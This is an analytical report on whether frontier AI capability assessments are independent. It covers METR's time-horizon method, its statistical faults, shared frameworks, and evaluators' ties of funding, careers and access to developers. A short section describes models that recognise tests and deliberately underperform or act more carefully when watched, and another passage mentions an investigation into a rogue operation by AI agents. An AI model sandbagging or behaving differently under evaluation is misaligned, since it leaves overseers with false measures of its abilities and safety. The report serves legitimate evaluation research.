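Better evidence on those points comes from the institute's two cyber ranges, simulated company networks for a model to attack. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack called "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. It completed the other range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10, which no model had done before. These results involve no human times and no fitted curve, so a fault in the time horizon could not have produced them. They do not give a doubling time, and the networks were small and undefended. But they support the broader claim that models' ability to carry out long cyberattacks is growing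 quickly, which is better supported than the close match between the two rates.

### Shared testing software

METR and the UK institute also share software. In January 2026 METR moved its time-horizon tests from Vivaria, a framework it had built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework that the UK institute developed and many others use. These frameworks start the model on a task, pass its commands to a computer, return the output and record the result.

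A bug in that process could affect every assessor who uses the framework, whoever wrote the tasks. If it cut off long outputs, for instance, models might fail tasks they could otherwise have solved. The bug could not affect how long people took on a task or how someone reasons from a test score to a verdict about danger.

METR compared the two frameworks, Vivaria and Inspect, by running five models on its original tasks in both. Between Vivaria and Inspect, the time horizons of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and from 94 minutes to 78, respectively, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164. Only GPT-4o and o3 had task scores that differed by more than chance would explain. METR thought that these two models were sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts, and that Vivaria's scaffold had suited them slightly better.

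When METR ran three models on its enlarged suite, the differences between Vivaria and Inspect almost disappeared. The time horizon of o3, for example, was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect. These gaps are small compared with the other uncertainties, since the uncertainty range for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Inspect was 71 to 437 minutes.

The comparison is good evidence that the move to Inspect did not introduce a large error. However, it could not have revealed a fault that both frameworks shared, and it used models much weaker than those of late 2026. Still, an open-source framework has many users who might notice a bug, and one fix corrects it for everyone. A bug in Vivaria would have misled fewer assessors but might have lasted longer. The framework is probably the least worrying thing that METR and the institute share.

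### Counting the sources

OpenAI recently reached a less reassuring verdict on one of its own models, placing GPT-6.2 Astra, but not the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, at the "High" level for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate set of tests for that level. OpenAI, too, has its own version of Epoch AI's index, which Mowshowitz discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

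The table sets out where the evidence for ten published findings came from. It covers Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and the UK institute.

| Assessor and date | Finding | Main evidence | Who made the tests or measures | Who ran them or supplied the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, late 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a low-risk improvement | Time horizon | METR | METR |
| UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 | Success on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% to over 40% in about two years | Autonomy tasks | UK institute | UK institute |
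| AISI, May 2026 | Cyber task length doubles every 4.7 months | Cyber tasks | UK institute (tasks), METR (measure) | UK institute |
| METR, June 2026 | Mythos 5 probably can't fully automate research projects of several weeks | 38 software tasks, trend, developer's information | METR (tasks) | METR, Anthropic |
| METR, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol would not allow full automation of AI research | Benchmark scores, trend | Benchmarks not named | OpenAI |
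| Anthropic, September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 is below the threshold for automated research | Staff experience, CoBench, capability index, research speed | Anthropic, Epoch AI (original index) | Anthropic |
| METR, September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 probably can't fully automate research projects of several weeks | 212 benchmark scores, questionnaire, interview, three tests | Various | Anthropic, METR (three tests) |
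| METR, November 2026 | Capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before | Internal company evidence | Anthropic, Epoch AI (original index) | Anthropic |
| METR, November 2026 | Mythos 5.2 is unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully | Speedrun, questionnaire, interview | Speedrun adapted from a public competition | METR (speedrun), Anthropic |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra is "High" for self-improvement, GPT-6.2 Sol is not | Self-improvement tests, capability index | OpenAI, Epoch AI (original index) | OpenAI |

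The ten findings draw mainly on data from Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and the UK institute. Five concern Anthropic and its models, and all five use information from Anthropic. METR's own tests are the only other source for those five, and some rely on them more than others. No model in the table has more than two sources of evidence behind the verdicts on whether it can automate AI research.

Even these four sources are not fully separate, since METR and the UK institute share METR's measure, and the two developers share Epoch AI's index. The effective number of independent sources is therefore at most four and could be lower, but nobody has measured how closely the assessors' errors are correlated.

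This count excludes Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and the US institute. Adding them could raise the number of sources if they used their own tests. If any of them judged its models with RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research problems, METR's tasks would have more influence than the table shows.

A system card can also make it seem that outsiders checked a given question more than they did. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by the UK institute and Apollo Research under alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Such tests can be valuable without adding evidence on whether the model could automate research.

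### What does not depend on METR

The table also shows that a fault in METR's task suite could have only a limited effect on the findings. METR's time horizon was central to just one of the ten, the one about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR's tasks also contributed to its verdict on Mythos 5, and its past measurements may have shaped its view of the trend. Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.1 relied on them only to the extent that METR's opinion reassured the company.

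Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 did not depend on METR's suite either. According to METR, the report relied on the staff survey described earlier, internal tests of AI research, and monitoring for signs of acceleration. A badly built METR task could not have distorted any of this evidence.

The UK institute's autonomy tasks are another separate line of evidence. The institute normally runs each task ten times per model. In late 2023 the best models almost never completed software tasks that would take a person an hour or more, and by mid-2025 they succeeded over 40% of the time. The institute used expert estimates to sort these tasks by length, so errors in those estimates could affect the result. But the result is a simple success rate that needs no fitted curve, and it agrees with METR's finding that models were rapidly becoming able to do longer tasks.

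A developer's private tests have a different weakness, which is that other assessors can't find faults in tests they have never seen. They can't copy those faults either, but the faults may still affect their verdicts if the developer sends them the scores, as Anthropic did with its 212 benchmarks.

Separate tests can also feed into similar judgements. Anthropic had no formula for turning its staff's experience, a CoBench score and an index into a verdict on Mythos 5.1. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) described how the company makes such decisions: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." Mowshowitz thought this usually led to good decisions, but disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for automated research.

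An assessor can use a developer's data and still disagree with the developer. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had access to a private version of Anthropic's August report and a large amount of other confidential evidence. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

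## How a time horizon is calculated, and the faults that could spread from it

The UK AI Security Institute used METR's method with its own tasks, so only some of the faults in METR's time horizons could reappear in the institute's results. Whether a fault could reappear depends on where in the calculation it arises.

### From test runs to a doubling time

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa, Ben West, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR proposed the time horizon as a way to compare models of very different ability. Ordinary benchmarks do this poorly because models soon score so highly on them that the scores stop being informative, while GPT-2, from 2019, would fail every task on a test hard enough for recent models.

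The calculation starts with how long people take on each task. METR uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If one person takes 1 hour and another takes 4 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the ordinary average is 2.5 hours.

METR then runs the model several times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve, known as a logistic curve, to its successes and failures. The curve gives the probability p that the model succeeds at a task of length t:

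p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50% whatever the value of β. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are (h/t)^β.

Suppose that a model succeeds on 80% of its runs at 15-minute tasks and 20% of its runs at 4-hour tasks. Its odds are 4 on the short tasks and 1/4 on the long ones. With time in minutes:

(h/15)^β = 4 and (h/240)^β = 1/4

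Multiplying the two equations gives (h²/3600)^β = 1, so h = 60. Dividing the first by the second gives 16^β = 16, so β = 1. The model has a time horizon of one hour, although nobody tested it on a one-hour task.

The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is 15 minutes in this example. METR's measured 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as its 50% horizons, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an earlier version of the same paper.

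METR picks the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. It also gives less weight to tasks that resemble one another. The 228 tasks fall into 79 families, and each task in a family of n gets a weight of 1/√n.

METR calculates its error bars by bootstrapping. A program draws task families at random from the suite, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks from those families and runs from those tasks, and fits the curve again. It does this many times, and the error bars span the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. They show how much the horizon might have differed with another set of similar tasks, but they don't account for errors in the human times or in the choice of curve.

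To estimate the trend, METR plots the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line. If the horizon grows from 1 hour to 4 hours in a year, it has doubled twice, so the doubling time is six months. If METR had overestimated both horizons by 50%, its estimates would be 1.5 and 6 hours, and the doubling time would still be six months. An error changes the doubling time only if it changes some models' horizons by a larger percentage than others.

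### How the suite has changed

METR's original suite, from March 2025, had 170 tasks, of which 14 took people eight hours or more. Version 1.1, which METR released in January 2026, added 73 tasks and removed 15. It also revised another 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or models could easily cheat. The new suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Of its 228 tasks, 157 came from HCAST, 66 from SWAA and 5 from RE-Bench.

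With the new tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Because the horizons of older models fell and those of newer ones rose, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thought the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, and said it had no rigid rule for choosing them. Two assessors could therefore choose sensible tasks, make no mistakes, and still get noticeably different trends.

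The longest tasks in version 1.1 took less than 30 hours, and the error bars widened as models approached that limit. The first four rows below are METR's estimates from January 2026, before it corrected its curve fitting. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
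| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

Kinniment and colleagues extended the chart in their update of 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Hamza Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. It credits these figures to the news site The Information. A 40-hour week is longer than any task in version 1.1, so the old suite could have measured such a horizon only by extrapolating.

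### Faults in the curve

The curve-fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 was a penalty that grew with β². Statisticians use such penalties, known as regularisation, to stop a curve from following random noise too closely. METR's Alexander Barry explained in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that the penalty made every curve slightly too shallow.

Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong model's horizon, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. The penalty therefore raised strong models' estimated horizons, which is why correcting it lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. It tended to lower weak models' estimated horizons, so it also made progress look faster than it was. Another assessor who used METR's code would have got the same distortion even with entirely different tasks.

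The logistic curve causes a similar problem even without the penalty. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of its runs at 15-minute tasks and 60% at 4-hour tasks. Solving for h as before gives a horizon of about 7.5 hours. If the model improves to 98% on the short tasks and stays at 60% on the long ones, its horizon falls to about 5.5 hours, because the curve through its results is now steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

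This happens with real models too. Strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks. A steep logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so the fitted curve becomes shallower to allow for them. Barry changed the data for Opus 4.6 to count every task under 15 minutes as a success. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled.

Barry tried eleven other ways of fitting the results. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Estimates for most older models changed less. A logistic curve with the same β for every model best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. Most of the alternative estimates fell within METR's intervals, but the alternatives mostly differed from the published figures in one direction, which suggests that those figures were too high for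 the strongest models.

Nguyen and Fithian examined a different assumption, that each doubling of a task's length makes the task harder for AI by the same amount. They found that this was roughly true for most of METR's tasks, but 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

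Their method allows for this flat stretch and predicted unseen results better than METR's on all twelve of their measures. The estimates changed most for six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The estimates for the strongest models barely changed. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' estimated ability directly, without converting it into human time, the rescaled chart was almost identical to METR's. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how models compare even where its time estimates are wrong.

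They also warned that longer tasks could have flat or steep stretches of their own. An assessor that used METR's formula with other tasks would avoid the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, which is specific to METR's suite, but would still assume that no such stretches exist.

### Faults in the human times

The human times are much less exact than they look. Barry estimated that 80% of individual timings were within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates were within a factor of 4. Averaging several timings reduces the error, but most of the long tasks have no timings to average.

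Random errors in estimated task length do not cancel out, because the tasks with the longest estimates are disproportionately those whose estimates came out too high. Many of METR's longest tasks are therefore probably shorter than it thinks, and a model that completes them appears more capable than it is. Any assessor that relies on rough estimates for its longest tasks will have this problem, even if its experts do not tend to overestimate.

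Barry measured the effect in two ways. Treating every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%. Barry also added extra noise to the task lengths, saw how the horizons changed, and worked backwards to what they would be without any noise. This lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 38 minutes. Barry was very unsure of the size of the correction and could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%. The correction made little difference to models before Opus 4.5, so the error would mainly exaggerate recent progress.

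METR's treatment of failed attempts has the opposite effect. If someone works on a task for six hours and gives up, that is some evidence that the task takes more than six hours. Kwa (2026) explained in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* that METR leaves such attempts out because people often failed for unrelated reasons. The remaining times come from the people who succeeded, who were probably faster than average.

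In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

If Barry's and ErnestScribbler's corrections are both about right and can be multiplied together, the newest horizons would stay roughly the same and the older ones would rise. Total growth since 2019 would then be about half a doubling less than METR's chart shows, which is a small difference over so long a period.

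ErnestScribbler could not test for one further error, which would arise if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. The times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the rest, so the longest tasks would be longer than METR thinks and progress would have been faster than its chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

METR's choice of people to time also affects how long the horizons are. Kwa noted that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the professionals METR hired. If METR had used their times, every task would count as shorter, and every horizon would be shorter too. This is as much a matter of definition as an error, and it makes little difference to the trend as long as METR keeps using similar people. But two assessors who hire different people could report quite different horizons for the same model.

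### Faults in the tasks

METR has few tasks of the lengths that matter most for measuring the leading models. The blogger shash42 (2025) pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models' horizons fell for much of 2025. With so few tasks, lucky or unlucky results on a handful of them could greatly change a model's estimated horizon.

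Running a model more times on the same task improves the estimate less than it would if the runs were independent. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that independent runs would all succeed or all fail on about 60% of tasks, but the actual figure was 83%. Repeated runs are therefore much like assessors who share their errors, and METR needs more tasks to make its estimates much more precise.

The instructions and solutions for 34 of the 228 tasks are public, including those for all five RE-Bench problems, so a model could have seen the answers in training. Leaving these tasks out changed most models' horizons by only 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes.

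Almost all of the fall came from RE-Bench. On four of its problems, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of its runs, whereas Opus 4.5 had succeeded in none to half. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 was also good at similar problems elsewhere. Barry concluded that the large drop probably showed how much a handful of tasks can affect the result. Leaked solutions would mislead another assessor only if it used the same tasks. RE-Bench is the part of the suite that others can most easily use, because it is public.

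Companies could also raise their scores without seeing any solutions, because METR has published a description of every task in HCAST. According to shash42, most of the original suite's two-to-four-hour tasks were cybersecurity contests, so a company could lengthen its model's time horizon by training it on such contests, perhaps without meaning to. The model would get better at cybersecurity, but its longer time horizon would suggest a broader improvement.

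The most widely shared fault in the tasks is probably that a program can mark them. AI companies train their models on huge numbers of problems whose answers a program can check, and reward the models for correct answers. Any automatically scored task could serve as a training problem, so METR's tasks may resemble what the models have practised. Kwa wrote that to avoid overestimating models, METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than the companies' training problems, which is hard.

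Using only tasks that can be marked automatically makes time horizons too long for work that is harder to mark. It will also make the trend too steep if companies' training improves models faster on problems that a program can check. An assessor that writes new tasks but marks them automatically cannot detect either error by comparing its results with METR's.

Assessors may also choose tasks in a similar way. Kwa said that METR, like most people who build benchmarks, mainly writes tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage in a year or two. If assessors leave out tasks that seem far too hard for AI, their suites will contain too many of the tasks that models are about to learn. Models would then appear to improve quickly on several suites at once, even if they had made little progress on the kinds of work the suites left out.

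Eventually a suite runs out of tasks that are difficult for the best models, which researchers call saturation. The model in the earlier example succeeded on 60% of its runs at 4-hour tasks. If those were the longest tasks available, its horizon of 7.5 hours would depend entirely on the assumption that the curve keeps falling in the same way beyond 4 hours. METR warns about measurements above 16 hours for much the same reason. Saturation also makes several of the other faults worse, because with fewer hard tasks, the result depends more on the shape of the curve and the estimated length of each task.

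### Which faults would spread

The table shows how each fault would affect METR's 50% horizons and doubling time, and whether another assessor would have the same fault if they used METR's method on their own tasks.

| Fault | Effect on horizons | Effect on doubling time | Would another assessor inherit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the curve fitting, before March 2026 | Too long for strong models, too short for weak ones | Too short | Yes, if it used METR's code |
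| Shape of the logistic curve | Probably too long for the newest models | Probably too short in recent years | Yes |
| Failed human attempts left out | Too short | Less than 10% | Yes, if it also leaves them out |
| Random errors in task lengths | Probably too long for the newest models | Probably too short in recent years | Yes, if it has few timings for long tasks |
| Few long tasks | Wrong in either direction | Wrong in either direction, mostly in recent years | It may have the same shortage, but its luck would differ |
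| Public solutions | Usually small, possibly large for single models | Usually small | Only if it used the same tasks |
| Automatic scoring | Too long for work that is hard to mark | Possibly too short | Yes, if it scores automatically |
| Saturation | Unreliable for the newest models | Unreliable in recent years | Yes, once models can do its hardest tasks |

Writing new tasks protects an assessor from leaked solutions and from errors caused by the particular tasks METR happened to choose. It does little about most of the other faults, which come from the method or from practical limits that every assessor faces.

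Several faults also make the newest models look too capable and recent progress look too fast. If two assessors share these faults, their doubling times could agree closely and both be too short. The main exception is leaving out failed human attempts, which affects the level of the time horizons much more than their trend.

### The critics and METR's reply

METR's chart has many critics. Nguyen and Fithian list several, including Nathan Witkin, who wrote *Against the METR Graph* (2026). Many critics ask whether the tasks represent real work and whether human time is a meaningful measure of difficulty. New curves and narrower error bars would not settle these questions.

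Kwa agreed with much of the criticism. He wrote that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and that small differences between leading models meant little. But he argued that METR had mainly wanted to measure the long-run trend. The tasks range from seconds to many hours, a factor of roughly 10,000, so even large errors in the human times should have little effect on the doubling time.

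An error that doubles a single model's horizon would hardly be visible in the long-run trend. A 10,000-fold increase is about 13.3 doublings, so if METR has overestimated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two, one of those doublings is false and the doubling time is about 7.5% too short. ErnestScribbler's results also support this, as does a check in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Without the very short SWAA tasks, growth between 2023 and 2025 was within 11% of METR's rate for 2019 to 2025.

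This reply is much weaker for recent progress. OpenAI's o3, added to METR's chart in April 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours, and Opus 4.6, added in February 2026, had one of about 12. The horizon therefore doubled 2.6 times in ten months, or once every 3.9 months. Barry's correction for errors in the task lengths reduces Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours and 38 minutes, which gives only 1.9 doublings, or one every 5.2 months. Kwa acknowledged a version of this point from his colleague Tom Cunningham, who had noticed that METR could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025 if its estimates for long tasks were wrong.

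Many people now care more about the recent growth rate than the long-run one. In the original paper, METR extrapolated the long-run trend and expected models to reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. A horizon of one working week in late 2026 that doubled every 3.6 months would reach one working month around the middle of 2027. The 10,000-fold range is good evidence that horizons have grown exponentially for years, but much weaker evidence for any particular growth rate over the last year or two.

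The data also leave room for different forecasts. Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four models of progress to METR's results. They described the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The data do exclude some possibilities, since METR had earlier found that exponential growth fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve. But if two forecasters who use METR's chart agree, it may be because they made the same assumption about the future.

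Other critics doubt that the horizons apply to real work. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared company data on AI use with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam obtained the extrapolated figures by converting scores on Epoch AI's index into time horizons, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. Faults in the curve or the human times are unlikely to explain a gap this large, because most of them change horizons by less than a factor of two. Differences between METR's tasks and everyday research are a more likely cause.

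*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* makes the opposite criticism, arguing that METR's chart probably understates progress because it requires the same success rate at every task length. People also fail more often at long tasks, so a model could match them while succeeding less than half the time. Judged against human success rates, models may be closer to human level than their horizons suggest. An assessor who copied METR's fixed 50% threshold would share this fault and underestimate models, which is a less cautious error than overestimating them.

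### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test could distort any assessor's results. If it deliberately does worse, its measured time horizon will be too short. If it behaves more carefully than it would in ordinary use, it will look safer, though its horizon may not change at all. The calculation can't correct for these effects because it uses only the model's successes and failures. Adding more tasks that the model can recognise would narrow the error bars without correcting the estimate.

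## People, money and access that assessors share

Assessors who use their own tasks and formulas may still share assumptions, or a wish to stay on good terms with the company whose model they are testing. This can easily happen because the field is small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts only a few specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government agencies.

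*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped every evaluation cited in 75 system cards. Developers carried out 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, and outsiders carried out the other 166 or so. The same outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and some had received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate. Their funding came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was more concentrated than chance would produce. The map covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so there may be other ties.

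### Careers

Several people who lead the assessors used to work for the developers. METR's *Beth Barnes*, a profile of its founder and chief executive, says that Barnes worked with DeepMind's chief scientist on forecasting progress in deep learning. Barnes then worked at OpenAI, where the job included setting safety targets and checking code-writing models for misalignment before release.

A critic of METR has also called its president, Chris Painter, "ex-OpenAI", which exaggerates his connection to the company. According to Barnes, Painter did some part-time contract work there on one of Barnes's projects. METR's page *Chris Painter* mentions a fellowship at the US Defense Department's AI centre and earlier work on machine learning for medicine, but no post at OpenAI.

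Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, previously led OpenAI's governance team. The institute has said that its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Paul Christiano, the former head of safety at the US institute, had also worked at OpenAI. He founded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where METR began as an evaluations team.

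People also move from funders to assessors and developers. Ajeya Cotra of METR once worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. METR has also hired Open Philanthropy's former chief of staff and someone who had spent seven years at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, joined the technical staff of the developer Anthropic in January 2025, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article in the newsletter Inside the Black Box.

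Barnes wrote that arguments about whether a model is safe increasingly depend on the details of how its developer trained it. METR therefore needs people who might otherwise work at the leading AI companies, and has to compete with those companies to hire them.

The number of METR staff who came from AI safety work depends on what counts as such work. Barnes wrote that only two or three of its employees at the time had been working full-time on technical AI safety when they joined. A critic replied that about half the people on the staff page had been around the field for four to eight years, and listed 14 of them. Their earlier work included grantmaking, doctoral research and summer fellowships. Barnes ruled out most of the 14 because they had never had a full-time safety job or their work had not been technical, but added one person the critic had missed. Barnes also conceded that an earlier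 wording of the claim was an overstatement.

The two were arguing about whether METR had drawn too many people away from other safety work, and counting full-time technical jobs makes sense for that question. But people can also pick up a field's assumptions from a summer fellowship or from friends, so the critic's broader count is a better guide to whether METR's staff are likely to overlook the same things, although it depended on which names the critic recognised.

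In the same exchange, Barnes named 30 people at Anthropic who had spent years on technical safety work at other companies, universities or nonprofits, and expected to be wrong about roughly two of them. The people who assess Anthropic's models and Anthropic's own safety staff therefore come largely from the same field.

### Money

METR is funded mainly by donations. METR says its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, and its other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It refuses money from AI companies and donations from employees of the leading ones, including donations those employees direct someone else to make.

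METR gets some of its money from governments. Besides the UK institute's support, a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess loss-of-control risks. There is little reason to think that this money makes METR more lenient toward AI companies, but it does give METR a way to bring its methods into the work of public bodies. If the European office came to share METR's view of a model, that might be because it had learned how to assess models from METR.

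*Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives $336 million as Coefficient Giving's total funding for AI safety research since 2017. Evaluators received only part of that, though some accounts say they received all of it. The article later uses the same figure for the funder's giving to all causes since 2011. At least one of these totals must be wrong, so the figure doesn't help establish how much evaluators received.

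The article's figures for single organisations are more useful. METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, and METR has since found a wider range of donors. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety methods, has investigated an incident at OpenAI alongside METR. It received about $25 million from Open Philanthropy over the years. Its annual revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Redwood's tax filing does not name the donors who stopped giving, and it had enough savings to carry on. But an organisation that depends on a few large grants has a strong reason to care what its funders think.

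Anthropic and OpenAI have both adapted Epoch AI's capability index. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists paid work for both companies, as well as for xAI and the UK government department responsible for science and technology. In 2025 METR paid Epoch AI to build a software engineering benchmark.

METR also has a more distant financial link to Anthropic. Its supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants and is backed by Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Tallinn is also the main funder of SaferAI, an organisation that scores AI companies on their safety practices. SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first, but has lowered its score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. The lower score is some evidence that such a link need not prevent criticism, though it doesn't show what the scores would have been without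 the link.

Such links may become more common. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* raises the concern that donations from the company's workforce will become the main source of funding for the organisations meant to oversee it. METR's ban on employees' donations protects it from the most direct form of this, but its funding page does not state whether the ban also covers employees' gifts to a pooled fund that then independently decides to support METR.

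### Access

Even a well-funded evaluator can't test an unreleased model unless the developer agrees. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that outside evaluations usually happen because a company has invited the evaluator or is paying for the work, so the company controls the terms.

METR also relies on the companies for free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a company withdrew them, METR would have to pay for much of its ordinary work or do less of it. METR does not publish the tokens' value, so outsiders can't compare it with METR's donations.

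The terms of access can give a developer power over what an evaluator publishes. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR said both sides had informally agreed that the review was only to protect confidential information, and that the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

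A company can also limit what evaluators see. In September 2026 Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI about an investigation by METR and Redwood into a rogue operation by OpenAI's AI agents. The letter cited a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the investigation and let the investigators see data from only one week of the operation. If the report is right, two separate organisations had the same gap in their evidence, and any agreement between them about what the agents did would not make up for the missing data.

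### Rules on conflicts of interest

METR won't accept payment from the companies it assesses, whereas Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market price. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluation should become a normal industry in which evaluators are paid for their work.

Apollo has rules to stop this from influencing its results. It won't accept a fee that depends on the outcome, or work that would misrepresent its research. It also refuses other grants and investments from organisations whose models it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in a company can't take part in evaluating it.

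METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. Former employees of AI companies may still own shares in them, which can be hard to sell or give away. Barnes wrote that OpenAI let shareholders sell only occasionally and did not let Barnes donate the shares. In September 2021 Barnes therefore signed a legally binding pledge to give away 80% of any OpenAI equity.

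Funders also have rules. Coefficient Giving bars its staff from trading shares in companies on a restricted list and from trading on confidential information. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that evaluators have proposed common minimum conditions on access, pay and recusal. METR's staff helped write a standard of this kind, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

These rules deal mainly with money, which is the easiest kind of conflict to define and check. Apollo's recusal rule would remove someone who owned shares in OpenAI, but not someone who used to work there or hoped to. Such rules can do little about assumptions, because people often don't know they are making them.

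### Which way these ties would push a verdict

The assessors' shared background may affect which dangers they test for. METR helped develop the idea of tying safeguards to measured capabilities. Many developers have since built that idea into their safety policies, and METR has continued to help companies write them. If METR and the developers have both overlooked a danger, the policies will contain no threshold for it, and a model can pass every test and still be dangerous.

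For dangers that the field already worries about, the same background could have the opposite effect. Many people went into AI safety because they expected AI to become very powerful and hard to control. They may be quicker than others to see ambiguous results as signs of this, and would then tend to overrate a model's autonomy. Shared beliefs would therefore make assessors too worried about some dangers and not worried enough about others.

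Assessors who are reluctant to contradict colleagues or a future employer would usually lean towards the developer's own conclusion. Developers mostly conclude that their models are safe enough to release, so this bias would mostly make assessments more reassuring. It would have had the opposite effect in November 2026, when OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at its "High" level for self-improvement, because an assessor who wanted to please the company would have had to agree.

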